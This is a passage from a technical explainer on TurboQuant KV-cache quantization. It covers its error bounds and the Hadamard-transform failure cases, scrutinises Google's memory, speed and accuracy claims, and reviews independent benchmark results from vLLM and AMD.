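| Many | 2.72 / 4^b | 1 / 4^b | 2.7 | 17.1 / 4^b | 17.1 |

TurboQuant's mean squared error differs from the lower limit by a factor of about 2.7. For inner products, Zandieh and Mirrokni's upper and lower limits are a factor of 17 apart. The gap is wider because TurboQuant-prod gives up one bit of rounding, which multiplies the error by 4, and the QJL noise multiplies it by another π/2. The abstract introduces both kinds of error and then gives the factor of 2.7 without limiting it to mean squared error.

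Each additional bit divides the error by about 4, so a factor of 2.7 corresponds to 0.7 bits per coordinate. A factor of 17 corresponds to 2 bits, which is a large gap when each coordinate gets 3 or 4 bits.

TurboQuant-MSE has no theorem about inner products, but it can estimate them more accurately than TurboQuant-prod. When the query is at right angles to the key, TurboQuant-MSE has no bias, and its squared error at 3 bits is about 0.033/d, less than a fifth of TurboQuant-prod's. In Zandieh and Mirrokni's tests on text embeddings, TurboQuant-prod estimated inner products more accurately at low bit-widths, but TurboQuant-MSE was more accurate at higher ones.

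### Which figures have a proof

The errors for 1 to 4 bits are numerical results for a normal distribution, which the rotated coordinates only approach as d grows. At 1 bit, the general formula guarantees an error of at most 0.68. The paper does not prove the figure of 0.36, although Ben-Basat and colleagues note that the analysis of DRIVE, the 1-bit predecessor of EDEN, gives an exact value.

Zandieh and Mirrokni present the formula as an upper limit for every bit-width, but the Panter-Dite result behind it is exact only as the number of bits approaches infinity. The paper does not prove that the limit holds for a finite number of bits, although the ratios in the table approach 2.7 from below, as they would if it did.

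All the guarantees are averages over random draws, but a running system draws one rotation and keeps it. *IVF-TQ* (2026), a paper on vector search, fills part of this gap by proving that the error of TurboQuant-MSE stays close to its average with high probability. It also bounds the inner product error for every vector on the sphere under a single rotation. Ann and colleagues prove a high-probability guarantee for TurboQuant-prod, but it covers a narrower range of accuracies than the one for RaBitQ.

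### A hard case for the fast rotation

The theorems assume a full random rotation, and their guarantee fails for the faster Hadamard transform. With that transform, the single-spike vector (1, 0, …, 0) described earlier has a squared error of 0.26 at 2 bits, which exceeds both the expected 0.117 and the theorem's limit of 2.72/16, or 0.17.

More random draws don't help. Zilca and Mendelson (2026), in *Approximating Uniform Random Rotations by Two-Stage Structured Hadamard Rotations in High Dimensions*, point out that the transform can send this vector to only two places, a fixed vector and its negative. The error is therefore the same every time, and its size depends on where the scaled coordinates, all ±1, happen to fall in the codebook. Other bit-widths give different results:

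- At 1 bit, the nearest centroid is 0.798 and the error is only 0.04, far below the usual 0.363.
- At 3 bits, the nearest centroid is 0.756. The error is 0.06, compared with a usual 0.0345 and a limit of 0.0425.

The problem also occurs with more than one spike. If a vector has four equal nonzero coordinates, the scaled results are 0, ±1 or ±2, and the average error at 2 bits is 0.24. Keys with a few dominant channels, like those in the deeper layers of Llama 2, somewhat resemble such vectors, but their many smaller coordinates spread out the values and reduce the effect.

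*ApexQuant* (2026) reports that replacing the fast transform with a full random rotation changed the error on real model weights by at most 0.2%. This suggests that failures like the one in the example are uncommon, although the fast transform has no guarantee against them.

### Repairing the guarantee

One remedy is to apply the transform twice, with new random signs the second time. For the single-spike vector, each scaled coordinate is then a sum of d random signs divided by √d, which has a bell-shaped distribution. Ben-Basat and colleagues prove that, for any input, the probability that a scaled coordinate falls below a given threshold after two transforms differs from the normal distribution's value by at most 1.28/√d, a gap that shrinks as d grows.

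For d = 128, that allows a difference of 11 percentage points, so the guarantee is loose for a single attention head. The bound can't be lowered below about 3 points, because Zilca and Mendelson prove that, for the single-spike vector, the difference from a full random rotation is at least 0.38/√d.

Zilca and Mendelson also show that the distribution of the whole vector does not converge to that of a full rotation as d grows. This doesn't affect TurboQuant-MSE's mean squared error, which depends only on individual coordinates. It can matter for methods that round several coordinates together, and Ben-Basat and colleagues prove that three transforms are enough for those.

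The extra transforms take time, so the paper also proposes a quick test for whether one is enough. The test adds up the cubes of the absolute coordinates of a vector of length 1. The total is 1 for a single spike and 1/√d for a perfectly even vector, and a low total means that one transform will do. In a trial on 1,968 groups of numbers from a small Qwen model, including weights and cache blocks, 82% needed only one transform.

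In *DASHQuant*, Feng, Indyk and colleagues (2026) keep a single transform and shift the codebook by a random amount instead. The position of a value such as 1 within its interval then varies from draw to draw. They prove that the error approaches TurboQuant's (√3π/2) / 4^b as the number of bits grows, for every input and every dimension. Their inner product guarantee is less practical because its constant is about 48 and it needs about 3.7 bits per coordinate on top of b.

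### Getting closer to the limit

The remaining factor of 2.7 in mean squared error comes from rounding each coordinate separately. This wastes part of the codebook, because many combinations of centroids lie far from the sphere on which all the vectors lie. Ann and colleagues designed BlockQuant to round two or three coordinates together. Like TurboQuant, it needs no sample of the data.

With blocks of three, the mean squared error falls from 0.0345 to 0.0271 at 3 bits and from 0.0095 to 0.0071 at 4 bits. With many bits, the ratio of the error to the lower limit falls from 2.72 to 1.77. For an ideal version that rounds the whole vector at once, the ratio is close to 1, so the lower limit is nearly attainable in principle. The difficulty is finding the nearest centroid among many candidates. A block of three has 4,096 of them at 4 bits, and Ann and colleagues use a lookup table to avoid checking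 them all.

Another way to narrow the gap, which TurboQuant does not use, is to give common values shorter codes. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), evenly spaced levels with such codes come within 0.255 bits per number of Shannon's limit at high precision, or a factor of 1.42.

### What happens after the attention score

The theorems cover only the restored vector and its inner product with a query. A language model then divides the inner product by √d to get a score, and applies softmax to turn the scores into token weights. Suppose a query and a key both have length 20 and d = 128. At 3 bits, the formula for TurboQuant-prod allows a typical score error of 1.34, enough to multiply a token's weight relative to the others by 3.8. For TurboQuant-MSE, the random part of the error is typically about 0.57, enough to multiply the relative weight by 1.8.

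Unbiased scores don't guarantee unbiased weights. If a score has a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σ², its exponential is too large on average by a factor of e^(σ²/2). D'Alberto notes that this factor cancels if it is the same for all keys. But errors grow with the length of the key, which shifts weight from short keys to long ones. In the example above, the factor is 2.5 for the key of length 20 and 1.25 for a key half as long. D'Alberto simulated attention at 4 bits and found that using QJL on the keys increased the divergence from the correct weights 2.25-fold.

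Errors in values do less damage than errors in keys, because the model adds the values up after softmax and independent errors partly cancel. Mean squared error can exaggerate the damage to keys. *HeadQ* (2026) points out that an error that shifts every score equally leaves the attention weights unchanged.

A guarantee for the weights has to cover all the keys in the context at once. *Fast Quantized Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2026) proves one for a faster relative of QJL. If every score is within ε/4 of its true value, each weight is off by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The proof covers n keys by dividing the permitted probability of failure by n, so each score must stay within its error limit with higher probability when the context is longer.

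### Errors across layers and tokens

*KVarN* (2026), which describes another method of cache quantization, explains how errors compound from layer to layer. Compressing the cache changes a layer's output, so the next layer computes slightly wrong keys and values, and rounding them adds more error. During generation, the altered keys and values stay in the cache and affect later tokens as well.

*KVSculpt* (2026) reports that, under a different compression method, the mean squared error of the model's internal state grew 220-fold from the first layer to the last on easy texts and up to 5,800-fold on hard ones. The error within each layer also didn't reliably predict how much the model's final predictions changed. One text had 2.4 times the per-layer error of another, but the final predictions diverged 14 times as much on the second text. A limit on the error of each vector therefore can't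 by itself guarantee that a model's answers stay the same.

### Data with structure

The lower limit applies to the hardest inputs, and the proof uses vectors spread evenly over the sphere. If real keys vary much more in some directions than in others, a method that takes those directions into account can achieve an error below 1/4^b.

Suppose half the coordinates have a variance of 16 and the other half a variance of 1. A random rotation mixes them, so every coordinate has a variance of 8.5, and at 3 bits the error is proportional to 8.5/4³. A method that doesn't mix them can use 4 bits for each high-variance coordinate and 2 for each low-variance one. The errors are then proportional to 16/4⁴ and 1/4², which both equal 4/4³. The total number of bits is the same, but the error is less than half as large.

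*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the cache. The method uses sample data to find directions that vary independently, and gives more bits to those that most affect the output of attention. It counts a key's error only along the direction of the query, and it allows coarse rounding for tokens with almost no attention weight. TurboQuant does not get these gains, but its codebook needs no sample data and its guarantee holds for any vector.

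## Google's own tests on language models

A limit on each vector's error doesn't guarantee that a model will still answer well, so the TurboQuant researchers also tested language models with compressed caches. In the April 2025 preprint, Zandieh and Mirrokni report two such tests, both run on a single Nvidia A100 chip. In one, the model had to find a sentence in a long text. The other was LongBench, a set of tasks such as answering questions and summarizing. Google's March 2026 post made larger claims about memory and speed.

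### Finding one sentence in a long text

Zandieh and Mirrokni ran the needle-in-a-haystack test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version Meta trained to follow instructions, with texts of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens. Every method had to shrink the cache to a quarter of its usual size. For the longest texts, that means 3.2 GiB instead of 12.7 GiB.

In the conference version of the paper, Zandieh and Mirrokni give these recall scores, which measure how accurately the model retrieves the hidden sentence:

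| Method | How it shrinks the cache | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | Deletes tokens | 0.858 |
| PyramidKV | Deletes tokens | 0.895 |
| KIVI | Rounds numbers in blocks | 0.981 |
| PolarQuant | Rotates vectors and rounds angles | 0.995 |
| TurboQuant | Rotates vectors and rounds coordinates | 0.997 |
| Uncompressed cache | | 0.997 |

SnapKV and PyramidKV keep the keys and values of the tokens that seem most important and discard the rest. If they discard the needle, the model can't recover it, so a test that depends on one crucial sentence is especially hard for them. Quantization keeps the keys and values of every token but makes them slightly inaccurate.

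KIVI, which Zirui Liu and colleagues published in 2024, is the only quantization baseline from outside the TurboQuant group. It stores a scale and a zero point for each block of numbers, and chooses the blocks differently for keys and values. A block of keys holds numbers from the same channel across many tokens, so a channel with unusually large numbers doesn't share a scale and zero point with other channels. A block of values holds numbers from a single token.

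Zandieh and Mirrokni conclude that methods with theoretical guarantees do better than those without. The scores fit that pattern, but the guarantees may not be the reason. The largest gap is between methods that delete tokens and those that round numbers, and all three rounding methods score within 0.016 of one another. KIVI also differs from TurboQuant in several ways, including its blocks, evenly spaced levels and lack of a rotation.

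The preprint doesn't give the bit-width TurboQuant used in the needle test. A caption describes the cache as more than four times smaller, and a quarter of 16 bits is 4 bits. The test therefore supports a reduction of fourfold or slightly more without loss.

### The LongBench scores

*OScaR* (2026), a paper on extreme cache compression, describes LongBench as a collection of 21 datasets in English and Chinese. The English texts average 6,711 words. Zandieh and Mirrokni used LongBench-E, a selection with equal shares of texts below 4,000 tokens, between 4,000 and 8,000, and above 8,000.

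The table combines the preprint's results with the revised 2.5-bit row from the conference version. Bit counts are per number in the cache, and higher scores are better. "Few-shot" tasks include worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Bits | Average | One document | Several documents | Summaries | Few-shot | Synthetic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | | | | | | | | |
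| Uncompressed | 16 | 50.06 | 45.29 | 45.16 | 26.55 | 68.38 | 59.54 | 46.28 |
| KIVI | 5 | 50.16 | 45.04 | 45.70 | 26.47 | 68.57 | 59.55 | 46.41 |
| PolarQuant | 3.9 | 49.78 | 45.18 | 44.48 | 26.23 | 68.25 | 60.07 | 45.24 |
| TurboQuant | 3.5 | 50.06 | 45.01 | 45.31 | 26.00 | 68.63 | 59.95 | 46.17 |
| KIVI | 3 | 48.50 | 43.38 | 37.99 | 27.16 | 68.38 | 59.50 | 44.68 |
| TurboQuant, preprint | 2.5 | 49.44 | 44.16 | 44.96 | 24.80 | 68.01 | 59.65 | 45.76 |
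| TurboQuant, conference | 2.5 | 49.74 | 44.88 | 44.01 | 26.75 | 68.39 | 59.07 | 46.03 |
| **Ministral-7B-Instruct** | | | | | | | | |
| Uncompressed | 16 | 49.89 | 47.53 | 49.06 | 26.09 | 66.83 | 53.50 | 47.90 |
| TurboQuant | 2.5 | 49.62 | 48.38 | 49.22 | 24.91 | 66.69 | 53.17 | 46.83 |

The figures in the average column match a weighted mean that counts the few-shot category as three datasets and each of the others as two. A plain mean of the six categories would instead give 48.53 for the uncompressed Llama model.

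At 3.5 bits, TurboQuant's average score equals the uncompressed one to two decimal places. This is partly luck, because gains in some categories cancelled out losses in others. Scores fell by 0.55 points on summaries and 0.28 on questions about one document, but rose by 0.41 on synthetic tasks and 0.25 on few-shot tasks. Compression evidently changed some of the model's answers.

KIVI at 5 bits scored 0.10 points above the uncompressed model. Rounding adds no information to the cache, so this gain is almost certainly due to chance, and differences of about that size elsewhere in the table mean little. Zandieh and Mirrokni give no margins of error. "Absolute quality neutrality" is therefore a strong claim to base on finding no measurable loss on one model and one set of tasks.

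At low bit-widths, TurboQuant scored higher than KIVI while using less memory. At 2.5 bits, it beat KIVI at 3 bits by 0.94 points in the preprint and by 1.24 in the conference version. Most of KIVI's drop in score came from questions about several documents, where it lost more than seven points and TurboQuant lost at most about one.

At higher bit-widths, TurboQuant's advantage is its smaller cache. At 3.5 bits, it scored 0.28 points more than PolarQuant at 3.9 bits. It scored slightly less than KIVI at 5 bits, but KIVI's cache was 43% larger. KIVI's two sizes are what 2-bit and 4-bit grids would need with 1 extra bit per number for the constants, so the comparison includes KIVI's overhead.

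Zandieh and Mirrokni write that their method outperforms the others on both models. For Ministral, however, the table compares TurboQuant only with the uncompressed cache. TurboQuant, at 2.5 bits, scored 0.27 points lower. The name Ministral is also puzzling, because Mistral AI's 7-billion-parameter model is called Mistral 7B and Google's post refers to Mistral.

KIVI and PolarQuant left newly generated tokens uncompressed in these tests, while TurboQuant compressed them. This put TurboQuant at a small disadvantage. If a model answers a question about an 8,000-token text in 20 tokens, the new tokens make up 0.25% of the cache. A 500-token summary of the same text would make up about 6%.

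### Sixfold compression and zero loss

In the Google post, Zandieh and Mirrokni claimed that TurboQuant reduces memory at least sixfold with no loss of accuracy. A sixfold reduction from 16 bits leaves 2.67 bits per number, but the LongBench setting that matched the uncompressed score used 3.5 bits.

| Bits per number | Reduction from 16 bits | Llama's loss on LongBench |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.6× | None |
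| 3 | 5.3× | No result in the paper |
| 2.5 | 6.4× | 0.62 points in the preprint, 0.32 in the conference version |

For a full Llama-3.1-8B context, 3.5 bits would reduce the cache from 16 GiB to 3.5 GiB, and 2.5 bits to 2.5 GiB. Only the 2.5-bit setting meets the sixfold claim, and in the abstract of the conference paper, Zandieh and Mirrokni report "marginal quality degradation" at that setting. The loss of 0.3 to 0.6 points out of 50 is small.

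The post's claim is about 3 bits, but the LongBench table only has results for TurboQuant at 2.5 and 3.5 bits. Any loss at 3 bits would probably be smaller than at 2.5, and might be too small to measure. TechInformed, a technology news site, also pointed out that the post claims 3 bits without compromise, while the abstract claims neutrality only at 3.5.

The needle tests behind the post's sixfold figure may well have used a smaller cache than the paper's, which was a quarter of the original size. But a perfect needle score at sixfold compression would only support a claim about finding facts, and the post claims "zero accuracy loss" without limiting it to that task.

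The post also doesn't specify the starting format for its sixfold memory reduction, though its speed comparison starts from 32-bit keys. If the memory figure does too, the compressed cache would need about 5.3 bits per number. Models normally keep their caches in 16 bits, so the saving in practice would be only threefold.

The earlier figures also vary, with Zandieh and Mirrokni's preprint giving a compression of more than five times in the introduction, four times in the needle test and at least 4.5 times in the LongBench section. The last figure matches the 3.5-bit setting if the 3.5 bits include the stored vector lengths. With two groups of channels and 16-bit lengths, the lengths take a quarter of a bit per coordinate, so adding them on top would give 3.75 bits and a compression of 4.3 times.

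Whether the 2.5-bit setting achieves the claimed sixfold reduction also depends on which split the researchers used. With the split in the preprint's example, which actually averages 2.25 bits, the total including lengths is 2.5 bits and the reduction is 6.4 times. With a split that does average 2.5 bits, such as 64 channels at each precision, the total is 2.75 bits and the reduction is 5.8 times, just short of the claim. TurboQuant-prod would need further space for the lengths of the residuals, and the preprint doesn't specify which version of the algorithm produced the scores.

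### The eightfold speed-up

The post's "up to 8x" speedup applies only to computing attention scores, using 4-bit TurboQuant keys instead of 32-bit ones. The speedup is measured against code written in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing.

The eightfold speedup matches the ratio of 32 bits to 4 bits. This is consistent with an operation whose speed depends on reading keys from memory, because the chip reads one eighth as much data. By the same reasoning, the speedup would be at most about four times over the usual BF16 cache and two times over an FP8 cache, assuming that unpacking the compressed keys takes no time.

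Producing a token also involves softmax, the weighted sum of the values, and all the layers' computations with the model's weights. If the inner products with keys take 20% of the total time, making them eight times faster would make the model produce tokens 1.21 times as fast. A fourfold speed-up would make it 1.18 times as fast. The inner products' share of the time grows with the length of the context, because the cache grows while the weights stay the same size. Measurements of complete serving systems are therefore a better guide to speed than the eightfold figure.

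For the broader claim that Gemma and Mistral ran faster with TurboQuant, the post's text gives no numbers.

### What the conference version changed

The conference version includes a speed chart that the preprint lacks. According to a reader's notes titled *2026 TurboQuant Online Vector Quantization with Near Optimal Distortion Rate* (2026), the chart shows how much faster TurboQuant computes inner products at 1, 2 and 4 bits, for contexts of 16,000 to 1 million tokens. The speed-up increases with context length. The baseline is einsum, a general-purpose function in the PyTorch library for multiplying and adding arrays. Serving programs use specialized attention code, so this comparison probably overstates TurboQuant's advantage. The notes list an A100 as the hardware for all the paper's experiments, so the H100 result comes only from the post.

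In the accuracy results, Llama's average at 2.5 bits rose from 49.44 to 49.74, which halved the loss from compression. Its score on summaries rose by 1.95 points, from clearly below the uncompressed score to slightly above it, while its score on questions about several documents fell by 0.95. The Ministral average and the 3.5-bit result stayed the same.

A different division of the channels could explain the new row. The reader's notes quote the conference version's description of a "two-tier channel-wise quantization strategy" in which outlier channels get more bits, but they include no channel counts and no explanation for the new scores. It is therefore unclear whether the researchers corrected the arithmetic. Kaitchup repeated the example of 32 and 96 channels in March 2026, with the same wrong average of 2.5.

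The post also names RULER, ZeroSCROLLS and L-Eval, three benchmarks that test models on long inputs. RULER includes harder needle tests, with several facts to find. The post's text gives no scores for any of the three. The reader's notes cover the conference version's experiments in detail but don't mention these benchmarks or any tests on Gemma. These results are therefore weak evidence.

Zandieh and Mirrokni released no code with the conference paper, so nobody could simply rerun Google's tests. Outside programmers had to build TurboQuant from the description and choose for themselves how to treat outlier channels and whether to include the QJL bit. A poor result from one of their programs may reflect these choices rather than a fault in Google's tests.

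### Why these tests are lenient

Small errors in attention scores rarely matter in a needle test because the right token usually scores far higher than the rest. Suppose a text has 104,000 other tokens with equal scores and the needle's score is 15 higher. Softmax gives the needle 97% of the weight. An error of −0.57 in its score, typical of the 3-bit example in the previous section, reduces this to 95%, and the model can still read the needle easily. If the needle's score is only 11.5 higher, the same error cuts its weight from 49% to 35%. Tasks that depend on many weak connections in a text are closer to the second case.

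LongBench has more varied tasks, but most of its texts are too short to need much cache. Two thirds of the texts in LongBench-E have fewer than 8,000 tokens, for which Llama-3.1-8B needs less than 1 GiB of uncompressed cache, compared with about 15 GiB for the model's weights. Only the paper's needle test uses contexts so long that the cache takes up nearly as much memory as the weights.

The answers are short too. *Some Thoughts on the TurboQuant Buzz on Social Media* (2026), a critique by a researcher in information theory, calls such benchmarks relatively easy because the model still processes the prompt with an uncompressed cache. Rounding errors then affect only the answer, and they build up little over a few dozen tokens. In reasoning, programming and work as an agent, a model may write many thousands of tokens, each computed from a cache that already contains the errors of the earlier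 ones. The TurboQuant paper has no tests with such long outputs. In LongBench's code tasks, the model only completes a piece of code, which takes far fewer tokens than writing a program.

The small size of the tested models also limits the evidence. An 8-billion-parameter model fails many difficult tasks even with an uncompressed cache, so compression can't lower its score on them. A stronger model would solve more of these tasks, and compression could then cause more failures. It may also tolerate rounding better or worse, depending on how its keys are distributed, so the results for Llama and Ministral don't predict its behaviour. Kaitchup notes that both models were already old by March 2026, and that the paper tests no hybrid model like Qwen3.5, in which only some layers have a growing cache.

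Kaitchup objects that the tests omit most newer methods, including many presented at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025. This objection is fairer for the 2026 version than for the preprint, which came out before that conference. But the preprint cites QuaRot, a 2024 method that rotates vectors before rounding them, and doesn't test it on the cache. A comparison with QuaRot would have helped to separate the benefit of TurboQuant's codebook from the benefit of rotation, which both methods use.

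Google's researchers also did not compare TurboQuant with an FP8 cache, the usual choice for saving memory with little risk. FP8 already halves the cache, so users need to know how much accuracy and speed they would lose by going from 8 bits to 3 or 4. vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* compares TurboQuant with both FP8 and BF16.

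## Independent tests of accuracy

Researchers outside Google have tested TurboQuant on larger models and harder tasks than the paper covers, using programs they wrote themselves. Unlike the published algorithm, most of these programs leave out the QJL bit, use a Hadamard transform instead of a full random rotation, and correct the length of the restored vector. The version in vLLM makes all three changes, and several later studies build on it or compare against it.

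### Which algorithm the tests measure

The length correction reverses the shrinkage caused by rounding. At 3 bits, a vector of length 1 has a length of about 0.983 when restored, and the correction stretches it back to 1. This also removes about half the bias in inner products, leaving them 1.7% too small instead of 3.4%. The correction needs no extra space because the program can include it in the length it already stores.

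vLLM's version also leaves the first and last two layers of the model in BF16. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FlagRot*, a paper on a competing method, ran vLLM's code on 12 models and found that its 4-bit setting really uses 4.9 to 7.1 bits per number. The exempt layers cost most in models with few cached layers. Qwen3.8-27B has a growing cache in only 16 of its 64 layers, so exempting four of them leaves a quarter of that cache uncompressed.

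A result for vLLM's version is good evidence about the core of TurboQuant-MSE, a rotation followed by a fixed codebook. It is weaker evidence about TurboQuant-prod and about the paper's 2.5-bit and 3.5-bit settings, which give outlier channels more bits. vLLM uses one bit-width for all channels of a key, and this might explain a poor result. Its other changes are unlikely to, because they generally help accuracy.

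Some papers seem to use the name TurboQuant for a different quantizer. Zuo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call TurboQuant a rotation-based method in the main text of *RATEQUANT*. In the appendix, they describe their version as "per-token asymmetric Lloyd-Max quantization with group size 128" and mention no rotation, although they specify one for QuaRot. An asymmetric quantizer also stores an offset, whereas TurboQuant's codebook is symmetric around zero.

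At 4 bits, this baseline raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text by 4.6%, from 10.24 to 10.71. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The baseline also lowered the model's average score on seven short tests from 60.4% to 57.4%. By comparison, *Read What Matters* reports that vLLM-style TurboQuant with 4-bit keys and values raised perplexity by only 0.45% to 1.74% on six other models.

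The KIVI baseline of Zuo and colleagues looks even less typical. At 2.5 bits, it raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B from 9.5 to 49.3. *Read What Matters* reports perplexity increases of 2% to 5% for KIVI with 2-bit codes and the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. The losses in *RATEQUANT* therefore shouldn't count as evidence for or against the published TurboQuant.

### The vLLM study

The most thorough test of accuracy is the vLLM study, which Eldar Kurtić, Michael Goin and Alexandre Marques of Red Hat AI published on 11 May 2026. They chose it to fill the gaps in earlier tests, most of which had used small models and short texts. They tested four models:

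- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct
- Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length before it answers
- MiniMax-M2.7, which has more than 200 billion parameters

The two Instruct models were tested on MRCR, an OpenAI test of retrieving a particular passage from a long conversation. The other two were tested on four sets of reasoning problems: AIME25 (competition mathematics), MATH500 (easier mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). These problems require long answers, which Google's tests hardly covered.

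Kurtić and colleagues ran each test five or ten times and averaged the scores, because the models' output is partly random. They compared four TurboQuant settings with BF16 and with FP8, which also computes attention in 8 bits. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 models. The retrieval score combines results for texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

| Cache | Bits for keys / values | Retrieval, Qwen3-30B Instruct | Reasoning, Qwen3-30B Thinking |
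|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 / 16 | 45.8% | Baseline |
| FP8 | 8 / 8 | 43.1% | Over 98% of baseline |
| TurboQuant | 8 / 4 | 43.0% | Over 98% of baseline |
| TurboQuant | 4 / 4 | 42.3% | 96% of baseline |
| TurboQuant | 3 / 4 | 33.5% | About 20 points lower |
| TurboQuant | 3 / 3 | 31.2% | About 20 points lower |

In retrieval tests, BF16, FP8 and TurboQuant with 8-bit keys scored within one standard deviation of one another, and TurboQuant with 4-bit keys and values did only slightly worse. But cutting keys from 4 bits to 3 lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, and then doing the same to values lowered it by another 2.3. Most of this loss occurred in texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, which are longer than any in the paper's needle test.

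Llama-3.3-70B lost less accuracy. With 4-bit values, it scored about 52% with 8-bit or 4-bit keys and 48.6% with 3-bit keys. It scored higher, 50.3%, with 3 bits for both keys and values. Extra precision in the values shouldn't lower the score, so differences of one or two points in this test are probably noise. At 64,000 tokens, the low-bit settings lost up to 8 points.

Reasoning scores fell most on AIME25 and LiveCodeBench. Even on MATH500, where the Qwen model makes few mistakes, it lost about 4 points with 3-bit keys. MiniMax-M2.7 was more robust but still lost up to about 8 points with 3-bit keys. With 4 bits for both keys and values, the loss was 1 to 4 points on most tests.

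These results contradict Google's claim that TurboQuant can compress the cache to 3 bits without any loss of accuracy, at least as a general claim about language models. Kurtić and colleagues didn't test the 3.5-bit setting, at which the paper claims no loss of quality, so they didn't directly refute that claim. But the small losses at 4 bits make it unlikely to hold for hard reasoning tasks, unless treating outlier channels separately helps a great deal.

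Despite the loss of accuracy, the most compressed setting made room for only 3.7 times as many tokens as BF16 on Qwen3-30B, short of the six times that a sixfold reduction in memory would allow. Four of the model's 48 layers are exempt from compression, and they take up as much space as about 20 compressed ones.

Kurtić and colleagues recommend FP8 as the default, partly because it is faster. They consider 4-bit TurboQuant useful when memory is scarce and advise against the 3-bit settings unless users have tested them thoroughly on their own tasks.

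### Keys, values and layers

A month later, the chip company AMD published tests that help show which parts of the cache are sensitive to compression. In *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference*, Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues (2026) adapted vLLM's version of TurboQuant to AMD's chips and varied one design choice at a time.

They found keys more sensitive than values. On Qwen2.5-3B, rotating 4-bit values and rounding them to TurboQuant's codebook gave almost no benefit over ordinary rounding to evenly spaced levels. They therefore use TurboQuant only for keys and ordinary rounding for values. Using TurboQuant for values was worthwhile only at 2 bits.

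The first and last layers were the most sensitive to compression in models with standard attention. Leaving one layer at each end uncompressed reduces the compression benefit by about 6%, which Chakrabarti and colleagues consider worthwhile for the gain in accuracy. For MiniMax-M2.5, they leave two layers at each end uncompressed, as vLLM does.

They also found the Hadamard transform both more accurate and faster than a full random rotation. The full rotation has the stronger mathematical guarantee, so this result supports the view that real caches rarely contain the inputs on which the Hadamard transform fails.

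The effect of low bit-widths depended on the model. The team tested three models on GPQA Diamond and on LongCodeBench, which asks questions about large collections of code:

- MiniMax-M2.5, which uses full attention in every layer, stayed close to FP8 with 4 bits for keys and values, but lost accuracy with 3-bit keys.
- Qwen3.5-35B has a growing cache in only 10 of its 40 attention layers. It held up well even with 3-bit keys or 2-bit values.
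- GPT-OSS-120B lost much accuracy with 3-bit keys when prompts or answers were long. Half its attention layers see only a window of recent tokens, but this didn't protect it.

Chakrabarti and colleagues attribute the weakness of GPT-OSS to its head dimension of 64, compared with 128 or 256 in the other two models. This fits the theory, since halving the number of coordinates doubles the expected squared error of an inner product between vectors of a given length. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the head dimension is the cause.

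Based on these tests and the vLLM results, 4 bits is a sensible minimum for keys in models that use full attention in every layer. Models with few cached layers can tolerate more compression, but it also saves them less memory.

### The case for and against QJL

TurboQuant uses QJL to remove bias from inner products, but QJL lowered accuracy in AMD's tests. On Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit keys and values, TurboQuant-MSE scored highest, at 73.6%. Every version that used one of the 4 bits for QJL on the keys scored lower.

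Chakrabarti and colleagues tested three kinds of random matrix for the QJL step. The one specified in the TurboQuant paper, which has independent normal entries, did worst. Making the rows perpendicular or using a Hadamard transform brought the score to within 4 points of 73.6%, and these two alternatives scored within a point of each other.

Using perpendicular rows in QJL's random matrix, instead of independent entries, reduces the variance of its estimate by a factor of 2.75, because the variance is then proportional to about π/2 − 1 instead of π/2. Some of the poor results for QJL in community programs may therefore come from using independent entries. But even with perpendicular rows, at a total of 4 bits, the random part of the squared error in an inner product is still about twice as large as with TurboQuant-MSE.

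QJL was especially harmful for values, reducing accuracy to between 31% and 41% when applied to 2-bit values. The model computes a weighted sum of the values themselves, so a method designed to estimate inner products is of little use here.

Softmax explains why unbiased scores can give worse results. Suppose that all keys and the query have length 20 and d = 128, and that one relevant token scores 12 higher than 100,000 others, whose true scores are zero. Its correct weight is 62%. At 4 bits, the two versions of TurboQuant change this weight in different ways:

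- TurboQuant-MSE makes the relevant token's score about 0.11 too low and adds a typical random error of 0.30. The weight then usually falls between 51% and 65%.
- TurboQuant-prod has no bias, but its typical random error is 0.73. The weight usually falls between 38% and 72%.

Random errors also increase the combined weight of the 100,000 irrelevant tokens before softmax divides by the total, by about 30% with TurboQuant-prod and about 5% with TurboQuant-MSE.

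Zandieh and Mirrokni's own tests on text embeddings are consistent with this. TurboQuant-prod did better only at low bit-widths, where the bias is large enough to be worth correcting.

Based on the errors given earlier for each bit-width, and with d = 128, TurboQuant-prod has a smaller expected squared error than TurboQuant-MSE at 2 bits only if the cosine of the angle between query and key is above about 0.5. At 3 and 4 bits, TurboQuant-MSE has the smaller error at every angle.

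QJL is more useful for longer vectors, because its noise shrinks as d grows and the bias it corrects doesn't. For d = 1,536, a common size for text embeddings, TurboQuant-prod is more accurate at 3 bits if the cosine is above about 0.3, and at 4 bits if it is above about 0.6. QJL therefore makes more sense for long vectors at low precision, especially when an application needs the actual inner products and not just their ranking. The short vectors in attention heads are close to its worst case, and vLLM's length correction already removes half the bias without using an extra bit.

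### Refitting the codebook

In *UltraQuant*, the same AMD team tested the refitted codebook, which lowers the rounding error on real keys by about a tenth. For d = 64, refitting moved the largest centroid from 0.342 to 0.288, so the theoretical codebook had placed its outer centroids too far out. Using the refitted codebook instead doesn't slow the model down.

With the lower rounding error, the score on GPQA Diamond rose by only 1.20 points. That gain could be due to chance, because the standard deviation of a single run in another of the team's GPQA tests was about 1.7 points. The team refitted only the 10% of layers with the highest errors, since most layers didn't benefit.

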